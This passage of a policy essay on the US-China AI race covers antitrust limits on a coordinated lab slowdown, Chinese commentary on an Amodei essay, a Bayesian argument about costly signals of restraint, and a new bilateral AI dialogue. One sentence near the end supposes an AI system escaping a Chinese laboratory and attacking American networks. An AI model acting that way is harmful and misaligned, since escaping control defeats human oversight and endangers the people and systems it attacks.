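American antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. The legal risk is lower if each company decides for itself to slow down after seeing a competitor do so, which makes outside evaluators even more useful. The government could also grant an exemption or order all of them to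 wait. Without one of these, the slowdown that employees petitioned for in July 2026 may be hard to arrange.

### How the call to slow down sounded in China

In his third step, Amodei asks China to accept limits on the pace of AI development. He defends export controls in the same essay and calls for stronger measures against distillation. Global Times interviewed Chinese analysts about the essay and concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their market position.

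Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that testing and auditing rules would slow competitors more than the leaders, who could afford the cost. Liang Huaixin, who studies national security, thought the language of safety reflected a desire to preserve the American advantage. China's Foreign Ministry said more generally that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI.

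Global Times cited the companies' spending to support this interpretation. Anthropic had agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power from several suppliers and more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years, and it was about to list its shares. The newspaper also repeated a claim that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That claim was too strong, because Anthropic had disclosed a pause in some of its training about two weeks before the essay, though a pause of a few weeks is easy to overlook next to ten-year contracts.

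Suspicion of American companies is reasonable here, even though it comes from a state-run newspaper that has its own reasons for it and seems to have quoted only people who shared its view. A leader that sincerely wanted to make AI safe and one that wanted to dominate could both ask a follower to slow down while keeping their own lead, so the follower can't tell from the request which kind of leader it is dealing with.

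The follower would learn more from an action that required a sacrifice from the leader. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is willing to hold back, and the leader then delays an important model. If a willing leader would do this 90 percent of the time and an unwilling one 30 percent of the time, the follower's estimate should rise to 43 percent. A second, independent action of the same kind would raise it to 69 percent, just above the 68 percent that a player in the experiment needed at a maximum risk of 60 percent. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was such a sacrifice, although the company's support for keeping China behind may have reduced its effect in Beijing.

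The export controls that Amodei defends as a way to gain time for safety therefore also reduce trust between the rivals. They may still be worth it if China would not have held back without them. A leader that wanted to keep both its lead and its rival's trust could offer something in return, such as safety research or limits on its own largest training runs that Chinese experts could check.

### The US-China dialogue

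Despite their distrust, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI about a week after the Global Times article, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in their names for the technology. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

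On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, planned for Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These were still plans six weeks after the announcement.

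Even modest results could be useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, a quick warning might stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. Shared testing methods could also help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is.

But neither country can tell from a channel for incidents how fast the other is developing AI, and neither has offered to slow down if the other does. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. If the Chinese government wanted to match American restraint, it could match only the short pauses that companies have made on their own.
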